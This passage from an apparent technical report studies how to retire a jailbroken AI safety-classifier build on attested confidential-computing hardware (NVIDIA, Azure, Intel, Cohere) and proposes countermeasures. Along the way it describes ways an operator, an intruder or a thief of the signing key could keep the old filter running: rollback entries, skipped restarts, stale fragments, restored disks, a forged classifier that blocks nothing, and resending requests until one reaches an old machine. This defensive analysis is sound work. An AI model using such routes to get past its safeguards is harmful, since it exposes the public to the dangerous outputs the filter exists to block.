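The ministry in turn has to trust the developer. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a malicious guest image supplied by the developer, or against a corrupt administrator of the key service. For high-assurance deployments, the company suggests source review, outside audits or evidence that others can reproduce the build.

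In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer loads the model's key and the release policy into a key service on the customer's premises. As with AWS's key service, whoever runs this one could technically bypass the policy, and could presumably put build 41 back on the approved list.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the key service runs on the developer's own machine. The developer could then itself remove build 41, but the ministry's machines would need a secure outside connection every time they started the model. A ministry that chose its own data centre to avoid depending on a foreign company might refuse that.

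### Build 42 goes through change control

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists the steps required after each kind of change. The developer first has to decide where to put the classifier. If it is part of the guest image, the parties capture new measurements, approve the policy change and "preserve rollback values", which keeps a way back to the old build. If the classifier's weights are a separate encrypted file, the parties register the new file and retire old keys under the developer's policy, which is meant to prevent a return to the old version.

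Many repairs would need both procedures. For example, when Anthropic extended its request filter to check answers as well, it had to change the code around the classifier.

| Step for build 42 | Who acts | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Capture new measurements | Developer, with the operator's launch settings | Test launches on each type of machine |
| Approve the policy change | Developer and key-release authority | Safety tests, legal review, an absent official |
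| Register the image and files | Key-release authority | A data-entry mistake, which makes the key service reject a good build |
| Restart machines on build 42 | Platform operator | Maintenance schedules, users' unfinished work |
| Retire old keys | Developer decides, key service enforces | Any machine that still needs the old key |

NVIDIA doesn't say how long these steps take. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) timed the automatic ones on a much smaller system, a 600-million-parameter language model running inside a trusted execution environment on Intel hardware. Attestation took a median of 0.07 seconds and loading the model took about six seconds. A much larger frontier model takes longer to load, but the longest waits at the ministry are likely to be for people to review the build and agree on a time to restart.

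If the classifier arrives as a separate file, the loader must check the file and then run exactly the copy it checked. Otherwise, a ministry could approve build 42's classifier and run a different one. Li and colleagues tested this risk by replacing a file of model weights just after the check. The replacement changed all 180 answers when the program reopened the file to load it, but none when the program used the copy already in memory. Storing the file in a read-only image also solved the problem.

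Before release, NVIDIA wants each site to confirm that an unapproved image cannot get the key. After the switch to build 42, the ministry could use build 41 as the test image. If the key service still releases the key, build 41 has not been retired.

### The trouble with preserved rollback values

Operators have a good reason to keep the old measurements on the approved list. Build 42 might crash under load or block half of the ministry's ordinary work. If build 41 is still approved, the operator can go back to it without waiting for another review.

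But that entry also makes the jailbreak possible again, because anyone else who can launch machines could use the entry. The instruction to preserve rollback values doesn't exclude builds the developer withdrew over a security fault, which are the ones an attacker would want.

How quickly an operator can roll back depends on what "preserve" means, which NVIDIA leaves undefined. An operator could archive build 41's measurements outside the live policy, in which case the key service would refuse build 41 until someone approved it again. This is safe, but if approval takes two weeks, the ministry must spend them running a broken build 42 or without a model. It could shorten the wait by keeping an official on call who can approve a rollback at night.

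A time-limited approval would expire without a second decision. For example, the policy could accept build 42 indefinitely and build 41 for another 48 hours, so the operator could return to build 41 if build 42 crashed on its first day. This would fit NVIDIA's design, since *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* already includes expiry and revocation among the requirements for reference values. However, the known jailbreak would remain usable for up to two more days, and the ministry would have to prevent whoever runs the key service from setting back its clock.

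For a dangerous jailbreak, even two days may be too long. The developer could instead prepare a spare build that combines build 41's serving code with build 42's classifier, and have the ministry approve it together with build 42. If build 42's serving code had a fault, the operator could then switch to the spare without reopening the jailbreak. The spare wouldn't help if the fault was in the new classifier, for instance if it blocked too many harmless requests.

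Another option is to let build 41 start only with a weaker model. The two models would have separate keys, and the key service would release only the weaker model's key to build 41. Users would still get answers, much as they do when Fable 5's classifiers pass a request to Opus 4.8. An attacker who used the jailbreak would get only the weaker model's help.

How long the old build stays approved should depend on why the developer replaced it. For a release like Anthropic's August biology classifier, which mainly reduced false alarms, a long rollback period does little harm. If build 42 fixes a serious jailbreak, build 41 should be removed from the live policy as soon as a safe fallback is ready, or sooner if the ministry can tolerate an outage.

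### Revocation by withholding the key

Removing build 41 from the policy stops it from starting again, but it does not affect machines that already hold the key. In one test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the developer disables the model's key. Decryption should then fail "during boot or startup", and the service should not run with old access. The tests don't cover disabling the key while a machine is already answering requests.

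A restart does close the gap. NVIDIA requires the guest to clean up temporary readable copies of the model when it shuts down, so the restarted machine normally has to ask for the key again. The last possible moment for build 41 to serve a request is therefore

end of approval + longest time between restarts

With a 48-hour rollback approval and machines that restart every 30 days, build 41 could still be answering requests on day 32. An operator who dislikes the new filter could keep build 41 running much longer by never restarting.

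The developer can't force a restart, because NVIDIA's design gives it no access to the customer's infrastructure. The design requires fresh evidence before key release but not repeated checks afterwards. In one of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, which uses attestation and key services from the security company Fortanix, operators monitor regular attestation signals called heartbeats. NVIDIA doesn't specify what happens if a heartbeat is missed. Since the developer writes the guest image, it could add a timer that shuts the model down unless the key service renews the model's permission to run.

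Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a different control for particularly risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. An intruder at the ministry could then start build 41 only while the key service was connected. Machines already running build 41 would keep running it.

### Emergency disablement

Sometimes the developer can't wait for build 42. For such cases, NVIDIA's change-control table includes emergency disablement, which stops key release for approved or suspect workloads. It requires a documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure. NVIDIA's Kubernetes version calls for a record of who disabled key release, why, what it affected and how recovery gets approved. The table doesn't name the authority, so the contract would have to settle whether the developer may act alone or needs the ministry's consent.

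Emergency disablement is much weaker than the shutdown of Fable 5 in June, when AWS revoked access for all users within hours. At the ministry, it would prevent new machines from starting, but those already running would keep serving with the broken filter. The service would lose capacity only as machines crashed or restarted. To end the exposure, the operator would also have to shut down every machine running build 41. A contract could set a deadline for that, such as four hours after notice of a critical jailbreak.

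The developer also needs to decide whether to remove build 41's measurement, which still lets build 42 start, or disable the model's key, which blocks both. Disabling the key makes sense if the fault might affect every approved build, but someone then has to restore the key or issue a new one before the repaired build can start.

Engineers at the ministry can't bypass the approval process by repairing the filter themselves. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows emergency access, but if that access changes anything measured, the key service stops releasing production keys to the machine's software until someone reviews, approves and registers the new measurement. The same rule would stop a saboteur who used an emergency to weaken the filter.

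### Approval by both parties, and two builds at once

Li and colleagues built a system for two parties that don't trust each other. One owns a private LoRA adapter, a small set of learned numbers that specializes a public model for a task. The other is a client with confidential text. Each party independently checks the machine's attestation before the owner sends its decryption key and the client sends its text. In tests on real hardware, both parties accepted three normal starts. They rejected a modified program that still reported its old identity, and a start with altered boot settings, before sending any secrets.

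That system runs one fixed image. For updates, Li and colleagues propose that both parties separately approve a new service manifest, which describes the software and model files. The owner would release the key after a new machine passed its checks, and the two parties would time the end of the old machine's permission around requests still in progress. Li and colleagues present this as future work and have not built or tested it.

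For build 42, the proposal would let the ministry refuse a filter it hadn't examined and let the developer stop supporting a filter it knew was broken. If they disagreed, someone would still have to decide what ran in the meantime. Leaving build 41 in place would favour whichever side was slower to act. If build 41's permission ended on a fixed date, the ministry would be under pressure to approve build 42 without much scrutiny.

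The client also has more power than the model's owner to stop an old build. In the existing system, the client checks the machine again for every new connection and can stop sending text at any time. The owner, here the developer, provides the key only once, when the model loads, and later clients reuse the loaded model. When a jailbreak is found, though, the developer will often be the one in a hurry to stop the old build.

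During the changeover, builds 41 and 42 run side by side. Li and colleagues want future tests to check that every request, before and after the switch, goes to a model and policy that both parties approved. For a safety classifier this is not enough, because both parties once approved build 41 too. An attacker can also resend a request until it reaches an old machine. If a fraction p of requests goes to build 41 at random, the chance of reaching it at least once in n attempts is

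1 − (1 − p)^n

If one machine in ten still runs build 41, an attacker who makes twenty attempts has an 88% chance of reaching it at least once. Moving 90% of the machines to build 42 therefore gives honest users most of the benefit but barely slows a persistent attacker. The operator could send all new requests to build 42 and let build 41 finish only the work it has already started. A long agentic task might still run for hours, so the parties need to set a time when the operator will end it.

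### What exact hashes offer, and their price

With a list of exact hashes, only individually approved builds can run. If someone steals the developer's signing key and signs a classifier that blocks nothing, a policy that allows any signed build will let it run, but one that lists only builds 41 and 42 will reject it. The list also prevents the developer from quietly loosening the filter, or tightening it until the ministry's staff can't do their work, because the changed build would need a new entry. And the safety tests apply to exactly the software that will run.

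A RAND report on protecting model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, supports this degree of control for the most dangerous models. Its two highest security levels require the code inside a trusted execution environment to be prespecified, audited and signed.

The protection this design gives depends on how well the ministry reviews each build before approving its hash. For a classifier, a useful review includes running the ministry's own attacks and ordinary requests against the new build. If officials approve whatever hash the developer sends, they get little more protection from a bad developer than a signature rule would give them, and the approval process still delays each update.

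The list also grows faster than the number of builds. In NVIDIA's tests, the key service must refuse a machine whose number or type of virtual processors differs from the approved configuration, even if it runs the same software. A ministry with three machine sizes may therefore have to add three measurements for build 42 and remove three for build 41. If it fails to remove one, build 41 can still start on that size of machine.

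A developer that issued a new build every month to 20 customers, each with three machine sizes, would create 720 entries a year. Firmware, kernel and driver updates also need new reference values, so the people reviewing build 42 may have other approvals waiting. A minimum-version rule would avoid most of this work, but it would admit builds the ministry has never tested.

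## Azure confidential containers: accepting signed updates above a minimum version

The confidential version of Microsoft's Azure Container Instances runs containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need, in a trusted execution environment on AMD processors. Customers can write a rule that sets a minimum version for these containers. Once a customer approves a supplier's signing identity, the supplier's later builds can start without a new approval. Retiring an old build takes more work because the hardware measurement includes the minimum version.

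Microsoft's documentation covers software in general and doesn't mention safety classifiers. Everything here about builds 41 and 42 is an inference from how the service treats other containers.

### Policies and fragments

*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the design behind the service. The cloud's software starts and stops the containers, and the design treats that software as a possible attacker. A program inside the protected virtual machine, the guest agent, therefore checks each instruction from the cloud's software against an execution policy that the customer wrote beforehand, and rejects any that the policy doesn't allow. The policy identifies every permitted container by the hashes of its files and fixes its commands and settings.

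The attestation report includes the policy's hash, so a verifier that recognizes the hash can determine which containers the machine can run for as long as it exists. Without such a policy, the cloud's software could start the expected containers, wait for the key service to release the key, and then add a malicious container.

In this basic form, the policy works like NVIDIA's list of exact hashes. Johnson and colleagues consider this a limitation of the design, because when a container needs a security fix, the customer has to change the execution policy and then every key-release policy that refers to it. They think many customers will want this strictness but some will prefer a looser rule.

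Policy fragments provide one. A fragment is a separate file in which a supplier lists more containers and which the supplier signs. The customer's main policy states which fragments to accept. An example in pkg.go.dev's *securitypolicy* (2024), the manual for a Microsoft developer tool, has four entries:

- **Issuer:** the identity of the signer, here the fictional company Contoso.
- **Feed:** the series of releases that the fragment belongs to, so that Contoso's signature on an unrelated product doesn't count.
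- **Minimum SVN:** the lowest acceptable security version number, here 1.
- **Includes:** what the fragment may add, here containers.

The fragment contains its version number and the hashes of its containers. A supplier can use Microsoft's *az confcom* commands to generate and sign a fragment, and to produce the entry that customers paste into their main policies.

Microsoft uses fragments for its own software too. A sample policy in Microsoft's *Pod Customizations* accepts containers from Microsoft's infrastructure feed at version 1 or above. The policy tool adds such fragments by default, for jobs such as connecting storage and supplying secrets. A ministry that listed all its own containers by exact hash would therefore also be trusting Microsoft's signature, unless it used the option to omit the default fragments.

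### Builds 41 and 42 under the rule

Suppose the developer puts each safeguard build in a container, lists that container in a fragment, and gives the fragment the build's number. The ministry's main policy names the developer as issuer I, the classifier's feed F and a minimum version m. For a fragment f with a valid signature, the rule is

accept f if issuer(f) = I and feed(f) = F and version(f) ≥ m

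| Fragment | m = 41 | m = 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Build 41 (known jailbreak) | Accepts | Rejects |
| Build 42 (repaired) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Build 43, which nobody has written yet | Accepts | Accepts |
| Build 42 from the developer's feed for test software | Rejects | Rejects |
| Build 99, signed with an intruder's own key | Rejects | Rejects |

With the minimum version m at 41, the ministry can start build 42 on the day the developer signs it, but the policy doesn't require this. The operator's software selects which fragment to pass to the guest agent, so an operator who prefers the old filter, or an intruder who knows the jailbreak, can still supply build 41.

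The policy also allows the classifier's container to start but doesn't require it to, so the operator could run the model alone. To prevent this, the program that serves the model must return an answer only if it gets a verdict from an approved classifier. The main policy should list the serving program by its exact hash.

The version number may not increase with every build. The tool's manual advises suppliers to raise it typically only for changes that affect security. A build that only reduced false alarms could keep the number 42, and the rule would not distinguish it from the previous build.

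### Raising the minimum changes the hash

To retire build 41, the ministry has to raise the minimum version, m, from 41 to 42. Both of Microsoft's sample policies include the minimum in the main policy's text. According to pkg.go.dev, the function that computes the policy's hash decodes the text and hashes all of it. Raising the minimum therefore changes the hash, and every party that pinned the old hash has to approve the new one.

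Microsoft's key service on Azure is one of those parties. If a key's release policy requires the old hash, the service won't release the key to a machine with the higher minimum. Customers who check for the old hash before sending data will also reject the machine.

Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* describes this process for the Confidential Consortium Framework, the company's software for services that several organizations govern together. The service keeps a table of trusted policy hashes. Members add a hash through one governance proposal, for instance when a container changes, and remove it through another. If they approved the policy that sets m to 42 but never removed the old one, a machine could still join with the old policy and run build 41.

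The rule therefore makes it easy to admit build 42, but retiring build 41 still takes about as long as it did with exact hashes. In the invented timetable from the first section, the ministry took 14 days to approve build 42, which reached all its machines on day 25. With m already at 41, build 42 would reach them on day 11. If the ministry began reviewing the stricter policy on day 8, when the developer signed build 42, it would finish on day 22. The machines can't adopt that policy while running, so restarting them would take three more days, and removing the old hash would take another five. Ordinary users would get the repaired filter two weeks sooner, but someone with access to the machines could still start build 41 until day 30, as before.

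The sample policies have a rule for loading fragments but none for unloading them, so a machine that has loaded the fragment for build 41 may be able to start that build again after moving to build 42.

The main policy's hash would still have to change if a separate fragment set the classifier's minimum version. Fragments can refer to further fragments, so the main policy could accept a "minimums" fragment from the developer that sets this minimum. The developer would then raise it by signing a new version of the fragment, but the operator could keep supplying the previous version, which still allows build 41. To prevent that, the main policy would need a higher minimum version for the minimums fragment, and adding it would change the hash.

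The attestation report also doesn't show which build is running. A sample report from Microsoft includes the main policy's hash but has no field for the fragments the machine has loaded. If the policy sets the minimum version m to 41, machines running builds 41 and 42 would report the same policy hash.

### Loading the classifier as signed data

The developer could keep the minimum out of the measured policy by treating the classifier as data. Johnson and colleagues tested this arrangement for an ordinary AI model. One container held NVIDIA's standard inference server, and a second obtained a key through attestation and opened an encrypted file system that contained the model. The containers' hashes don't depend on which model is in that file system. Running in the trusted execution environment reduced the number of answers per second by 26%, and enforcing the policy reduced it by another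 1%.

Encryption alone doesn't identify the version of a file. For a safety classifier, the loader, which is the program that fetches the weights, would also need to check a signature and report what it found:

1. The ministry approves the loader by its exact hash. The developer's public key is built into it.
2. The loader fetches the classifier with a signed manifest. The manifest states the version, the hash of the weights, the thresholds and the model that the classifier fits.
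3. The loader checks the signature and the hash, then runs the same copy that it checked.
4. The loader asks the processor for an attestation report that covers the classifier's version and hash.
5. The key service checks the loader's hash, compares the classifier's version with m, and releases the model's key if both pass.

The fourth step is essential because the loader's own hash is the same whichever classifier it has loaded. AMD's reports have room for 512 bits of the software's choosing, called report data. The loader could fill this field with

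report data = H(K ‖ v ‖ h ‖ n)

Here H is a hash function, K is a new public key made inside the environment, v is the classifier's version, h is the classifier's hash, n is the verifier's nonce, and ‖ joins values end to end. The loader sends K, v and h with the report. The key service recomputes the hash, so a loader that had declared version 42 to the processor could not use the same report to claim version 43.

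With this arrangement, the minimum version, m, can be set in the key service's own policy. The owner raises it from 41 to 42 by editing one number, and no hash changes. Before sending any data, a customer can set a higher minimum or accept only one value of h. Machines that already hold the model's key would still have to restart or attest again.

The processor signs whatever the software puts into report data without checking that it is true. The key service can rely on v only because it trusts the loader's code and nothing else in the virtual machine can write a false claim. In Johnson and colleagues' design, privileged containers can request reports. If the main policy also accepted fragments, a signer could add such a container and have it report version 42 while version 41 was running.

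The loader also can't safely keep its own record of the highest version it has run. Johnson and colleagues warn that their protection for writable disks detects altered data but doesn't detect when someone restores an old, valid copy. An operator could restore last month's disk, on which the highest recorded version was still 41. The minimum version has to come from somewhere the operator can't roll back, such as a key service that another party controls.

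A repair that changes the surrounding code, as Anthropic's extension of its request filter did, doesn't fit into a data file and would still need a new loader and a new hash. The time this approach saves depends on how many repairs change only weights and thresholds.

### Minimums in CoRIM and Intel SGX

A supplier also needs a way to tell a verifier which versions are acceptable. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard format for this, called CoRIM. It is an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, last updated in November 2026. Software makers use CoRIM to put their reference values in a document, which they can sign and send to verifiers.

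CoRIM has separate fields for a program's hash, its ordinary version and its security version number. The ordinary version typically changes with every update. The security version can be given as an exact value (svn) or a minimum (min-svn), so a min-svn of 42 matches version 42 and every later version. An earlier draft, IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), calls the minimum an encoding shortcut, because a supplier would otherwise need a separate record for each acceptable state.

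According to Birkholz and colleagues, a build with a lower svn than the latest "may or may not be in a security critical condition", but one below min-svn is unsafe for normal use. The developer could therefore release build 42 and leave the minimum at 41 if the repair was minor, or raise the minimum immediately if the jailbreak was serious. Because CoRIM documents go to the verifier and are not part of the measured software, a new minimum doesn't change any machine's hash. A document can have a validity period, after which the verifier needs a new one.

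Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects part of a single program, lets the owner trust either a specific build or a signer. An SGX report contains one hash that identifies the exact build and another that identifies the key that signed it. In policies for Intel's attestation service, the owner can require either hash. The owner can also require an exact security version or a minimum one, but not both in the same policy.

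| System | Where the minimum is | What raising it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Azure policy fragments | In the measured main policy | New hash, new approvals, restarts |
| Measured loader with signed weights | In the key service's policy | Editing one number |
| CoRIM | In a document for the verifier | Issuing a new document |
| Intel SGX | In the verifier's policy | Editing one number |

These tests are easy to combine badly. One of Microsoft's example key-release rules for SGX requires a particular signer, a particular build hash and a version greater than 1. Because the rule requires that hash, a later build with different code would fail however high its version number. The version comparison is also strict, so an owner who copied the pattern and wrote "greater than 42" to allow build 42 and later would exclude build 42.

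### What a signing key can admit

Under a minimum-version rule, the filter is only as trustworthy as the people and machines that can sign a build. An attacker with a stolen key could sign a classifier that blocks nothing, number it 1,000, and pass the checks on issuer, feed and minimum version. Raising the minimum wouldn't help, because the attacker could choose a higher number. The ministry would have to stop trusting the stolen key. If Azure's main policy named that key's owner as issuer, replacing the issuer would change the policy's hash again.

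The thief would also need to get the false build onto the ministry's machines. An operator who wanted the filter gone, or an intruder on the ministry's network, could put it there. Microsoft says attackers have repeatedly used stolen signing certificates and compromised build systems to distribute malicious updates. Requiring several people to sign each release would make theft harder.

The key's rightful owner can misuse it too. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, considers a service provider that signs a version of its software that secretly copies users' conversations and presents it as a security update, possibly because a local authority has forced it to. Similarly, a developer could sign a weaker classifier or mistakenly release a test build with the filter turned off, and the ministry's rule would accept either one.

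Despite these risks, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues argue against making updates wait for every user's review, because cloud services often change weekly, sometimes to fix an urgent fault, and reviewers miss serious flaws that come to light years later. They instead propose a public record of every signed release, so that a bad one leaves evidence against whoever signed it. This should deter a company with a reputation to protect. It protects less well against someone who wants a single dangerous answer, who may get it before an auditor checks the record.

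Researchers find new jailbreaks regularly, and each day an update is delayed leaves the old filter exposed to them. Theft of the signing key is much less likely, but the thief could remove the filter entirely at every site where they had help. Requiring exact hashes seems worth the delay for a model that could do great harm without a filter, provided the ministry really tests each build.

A measured loader could reduce the damage from a bad signature by testing each new classifier before using it. For example, it could run a fixed set of dangerous requests and refuse any classifier that let too many through. This would catch the crudest sabotage and the build with its filter turned off. But a thief who knew the test requests could train a classifier to block those and little else.

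An upper limit on the version would not stop someone who had stolen the signing key. If the ministry accepted builds 42 to 44 and reviewed anything later, an honest developer could not introduce build 45 without the ministry's knowledge. But a thief could sign a second, different build 43, and the rule would accept both because it compares only version numbers.

### One number for several filters

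A minimum-version rule relies on higher-numbered builds being at least as good as lower-numbered ones. This is true if every build keeps all earlier repairs. A developer that maintains two release lines can break this pattern without making any mistake in training.

Suppose build 42 repairs the cybersecurity filter. A week later, somebody finds a jailbreak in the biology filter, and one customer can't yet move to build 42 because its serving code crashes on that customer's machines. The developer adds the biology repair to the old build 41 and releases the result as build 43. Build 44 then combines both repairs. In this table, a filter at level 1 has a known jailbreak and a filter at level 2 has the repair:

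| Build | Cybersecurity | Biology | One minimum: 42 | Both filters at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 1 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 42 | 2 | 1 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 43 | 1 | 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 44 | 2 | 2 | Accepts | Accepts |

A ministry that set its minimum at 42 to close the cybersecurity jailbreak would also accept build 43, which reopens it. Swapping the two builds' numbers wouldn't solve this, because a minimum can't accept the lower-numbered build without also accepting the higher one. One site may need the cybersecurity repair and another the biology repair, and whichever site needs the lower-numbered build would have to accept the other build too.

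Separate minimums solve this part of the problem. With one version number for each field, the rule becomes

v_cyber ≥ m_cyber and v_bio ≥ m_bio

Hardware makers already report separate version numbers for different components. Microsoft's sample report for an AMD machine lists 3 for the boot loader, 8 for the processor's security firmware and 115 for its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. CoRIM can label each measured part of a system, so a supplier can set a minimum version for each. On Azure, the developer could publish the two filters as separate containers in separate feeds, each with its own minimum version in the main policy.

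Parts with separate versions can be run in combinations that nobody has tested. If a policy accepted four versions each of a cybersecurity filter, a biology filter and the code around them, machines could run 64 combinations. The developer could instead sign only complete bundles that it had tested and list each field's version in the manifest. The key service would then check each field's minimum version, and the operator could not mix parts from different bundles. A single classifier that covers both fields can also have two version numbers, but the developer has to retest both fields after each retraining.

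Even with separate version numbers, a higher number doesn't mean a stricter classifier. Anthropic's August biology update blocked far less than the classifier it replaced. A ministry that wanted to keep the broad block couldn't do so by setting a minimum version, because the looser classifier would have the higher number. The developer could publish separate feeds, such as "biology, broad" and "biology, narrow", and fix jailbreaks in both. The ministry would choose how much to block by choosing a feed, and the minimum version would only ensure that the classifier had the latest fixes. The developer would then have to retrain and test two biology classifiers whenever someone found a new jailbreak.

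## Intel's platform updates: retiring vulnerable versions by a deadline

A policy based on exact hashes or a minimum version either accepts build 41 or rejects it. Intel retires faulty versions of its firmware more gradually. When someone finds a flaw in SGX or TDX (a newer Intel technology that protects whole virtual machines), Intel releases a fix and publishes signed data that marks unfixed versions as out of date. Verifiers can keep accepting those versions for a while before they refuse them. Intel calls this process trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, where the TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

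Intel uses TCB recovery only for the platform underneath a program, so any lesson for builds 41 and 42 is an inference.

### From a flaw to an "out of date" result

Intel generally announces a flaw only once a fix exists. The fix raises the security version number of the faulty component, such as the microcode or the TDX module (the software that manages protected virtual machines). Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the fixes each type of processor needs. Operators can load some fixes while the machine is running, but others require a BIOS update from the machine's manufacturer.

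Intel then signs new reference data for verifiers. For each type of processor, the data lists combinations of component versions, newest first, each with a result. According to Intel's documentation for this service, the verifier starts at the top and takes the first entry for which every component has at least the listed version.

In one SGX example, two entries differ only in the version they require of an Intel support program. The first requires at least version 11 and returns "UpToDate", while the second requires at least version 5 and returns "OutOfDate". A machine with version 7 matches only the second entry, so it is "OutOfDate". A machine with version 4 matches neither, and Intel treats it as unsupported.

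One old component moves a machine down the list, however new the others are. The comparison therefore works like setting a separate minimum version for each of the cybersecurity and biology filters.

Releasing a fix doesn't automatically change any machine's attestation result. In August 2026, Intel released microcode for a medium-severity flaw in its Xeon 6 processors but had not yet carried out the planned recovery (Intel, 2026). Until Intel publishes the new reference data, machines without the fix won't count as out of date because of that flaw.

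### Seven results instead of two

A verifier can receive seven results for an Intel platform. The last column suggests what each could mean for a safety classifier:

| Intel's result | Meaning for the platform | Possible meaning for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | It has the current fixes | Build 42, correctly set up |
| SWHardeningNeeded | It is current, but the protected program may also need changes | Build 42, with serving code that needs a repair |
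| ConfigurationNeeded | It is current, but its settings may need changes | Build 42, with the wrong threshold |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of these problems may apply | Build 42, with both problems |
| OutOfDate | It lacks current fixes | Build 41, before its deadline |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | It lacks fixes and may need new settings | Build 41, with the wrong threshold |
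| Revoked | Intel no longer considers it trustworthy | Build 41, after its deadline |

The owner of a yes-or-no policy can also set a deadline by putting an expiry date on the approval of build 41. But until that date, a customer gets the same "yes" for both builds, with no warning that some machines are about to stop. With graded results, the ministry could count the machines still running build 41 and contact whoever was responsible for them. Different parties could also respond differently to the same result. One key service might accept an out-of-date build for a week, while another might give it only the key to a weaker model.

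According to a 2023 Intel guide, the company's first attestation service for SGX gave all its customers the same grace period for installing updates. Without one, a new fix could have cut off many users who hadn't yet had a chance to update. But some software vendors wanted a longer period, and others wanted a shorter one or none at all. The service couldn't reasonably apply several policies, so under the newer system verifiers fetch the reference data and can set their own grace periods.

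### A year between early and standard data

Intel releases each new set of reference data on two schedules. "Early" data is usually available on the day Intel discloses the flaws, and "standard" data 12 months later. A verifier that doesn't ask for either gets the standard data. These are the dates for the three most recent recoveries that Intel lists:

| Recovery | Early data | Standard data |
|---|---|---|
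| 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
| 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

According to Beekman's *Act now* (2025), the gap was at most six weeks until Intel extended it to six months for a recovery in March 2024 and to 12 months for one in November 2024.

To complete Recovery 20, operators of servers with fourth-generation Xeon processors had to install a BIOS update with new microcode and version 1.5.16 of the TDX module. Verifiers using early data could report unpatched servers as out of date from August 12, 2025, while those using standard data didn't require the fixes until August 12, 2026.

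In February 2026, Intel (2026) published an advisory on further flaws in these servers' TDX modules, affecting versions up to 1.5.20. The most serious flaw could let an attacker who controlled the host software gain further privileges and read or alter protected data. On August 11, the day before the standard data caught up with recovery 20, Intel (2026) published another advisory, on flaws in versions up to 1.5.28. A server with version 1.5.16 and all the other fixes from recovery 20 therefore counted as up to date under the standard data, even though both newer advisories applied to it.

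Enforcement dates can also slip. Intel planned to start enforcing one set of updates in its live service on July 19, 2022, but postponed this after the updates caused problems on some products, aiming for no later than April 18, 2023. Labels can also be wrong. In May 2025, Intel released early data that listed a BIOS update as required for some machines that needed only a simpler update, and planned to correct it in August. If a developer wrongly marked build 42 as out of date, a ministry with a strict policy could lose its model.

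The long overlap also gave operators a way to hide missing updates. Both sets of data had valid signatures, and Beekman points out that a verifier relying only on Intel's signature couldn't tell them apart. An operator could supply the older set and put off an update for 12 months without the customer noticing. Beekman works at Fortanix, which sells attestation services and raised the problem with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of recovery numbers, so a verifier can now check that the data it receives is recent enough.

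### Who decides whether an old version may run

The relying party decides how to act on the result Intel assigns to a version. Intel's *Platform TCB*, a guide for users of its Trust Authority verification service, warns that cloud providers need time to patch all their machines. A policy that accepts only "UpToDate" could therefore reject machines that still meet the customer's own standard. The guide includes sample rules that set an earliest acceptable date or refuse machines affected by particular security advisories. Another sample accepts a machine if it is up to date or its version's date is less than seven months old.

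That seven-month rule would need two changes before anyone used it for classifiers. First, the seven months would have to start when the flaw is discovered. They currently start on the date of the installed version, so if build 41 was eight months old when the jailbreak appeared, it would get no grace period, while a build from the previous week would get almost seven months. Second, the owner would have to exclude revoked builds explicitly, because the rule accepts any version less than seven months old, whatever its status.

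A relying party can also refuse to allow any grace period. Secret Network is a blockchain whose computers handle private data inside SGX. In an upgrade on November 2, 2022, it ejected machines that were vulnerable to a processor flaw and deleted their secrets (Secret Network, 2022). The machines could rejoin only after their operators had patched all known vulnerabilities.

As in NVIDIA's design, a deadline works only if machines have to attest regularly. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) points out that a protected virtual machine gets no notice when the operator updates the platform or moves it to another host. The virtual machine therefore has no way to detect when a new report is due.

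### Version floors in Cohere's service

The AI company Cohere offers Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs its models in trusted execution environments on AMD or Intel processors. A program on the customer's side checks the attestation before each session and refuses to send data if the check fails. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists the fields that customers can inspect:

| What the customer inspects | Expected result |
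|---|---|
| AMD boot loader, trusted operating system, firmware and microcode | Versions at or above the policy's minimum |
| Intel platform status | "UpToDate"; Cohere's app shows "OutOfDate" as a warning, not a failure |
| Software in the protected environment | Measurements that match approved values |

The AMD version check is a yes-or-no test, but for an out-of-date Intel machine, Cohere advises customers with sensitive work to check which security advisories apply. Each new software build needs its own approval, as in NVIDIA's design. None of the published fields is for a safety classifier.

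AMD platforms also enforce a minimum firmware version themselves. *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (2026) explains that each report includes a "committed" version, and the platform refuses to roll back below it. Verifiers will reject old firmware if the minimum in their policy is raised, but stopping the operator from reinstalling it requires raising the committed version.

For AMD machines, the customer's program does the appraisal itself, using policies that Cohere signs and publishes. For Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority applies a registered policy and issues a token that, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, lasts only a few minutes. In both cases, a stricter policy can take effect without a machine restart, whereas in NVIDIA's design it would have to wait for one.

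This kind of check works well for customers protecting their own data. It is much weaker as a way to retire a safety classifier, because the customer may be the one trying to use the jailbreak, and someone who wants to reach build 41 won't refuse to connect to it. The deadline therefore has to be part of the policy that releases the model's key, or of some other control that users can't skip.

### Two deadlines for build 41

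Suppose the developer marks build 41 as out of date on the day it signs build 42, and revokes it when the grace period ends. The contract sets that period at 30 days for a jailbreak near the bottom of the severity scale and two days for a critical one. Each machine must attest again every day, and stops serving if the key service finds its build has been revoked. Build 41 can therefore answer requests for at most a day after the developer revokes it.

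In the invented timetable from the first section, the developer signs build 42 on day 8, the ministry approves it on day 22, and the ministry removes build 41 from its policy on day 30.

| | Minor jailbreak | Critical jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period | 30 days | 2 days |
| Developer revokes build 41 | Day 38 | Day 10 |
| Last machine on build 41 stops, at the latest | Day 39 | Day 11 |
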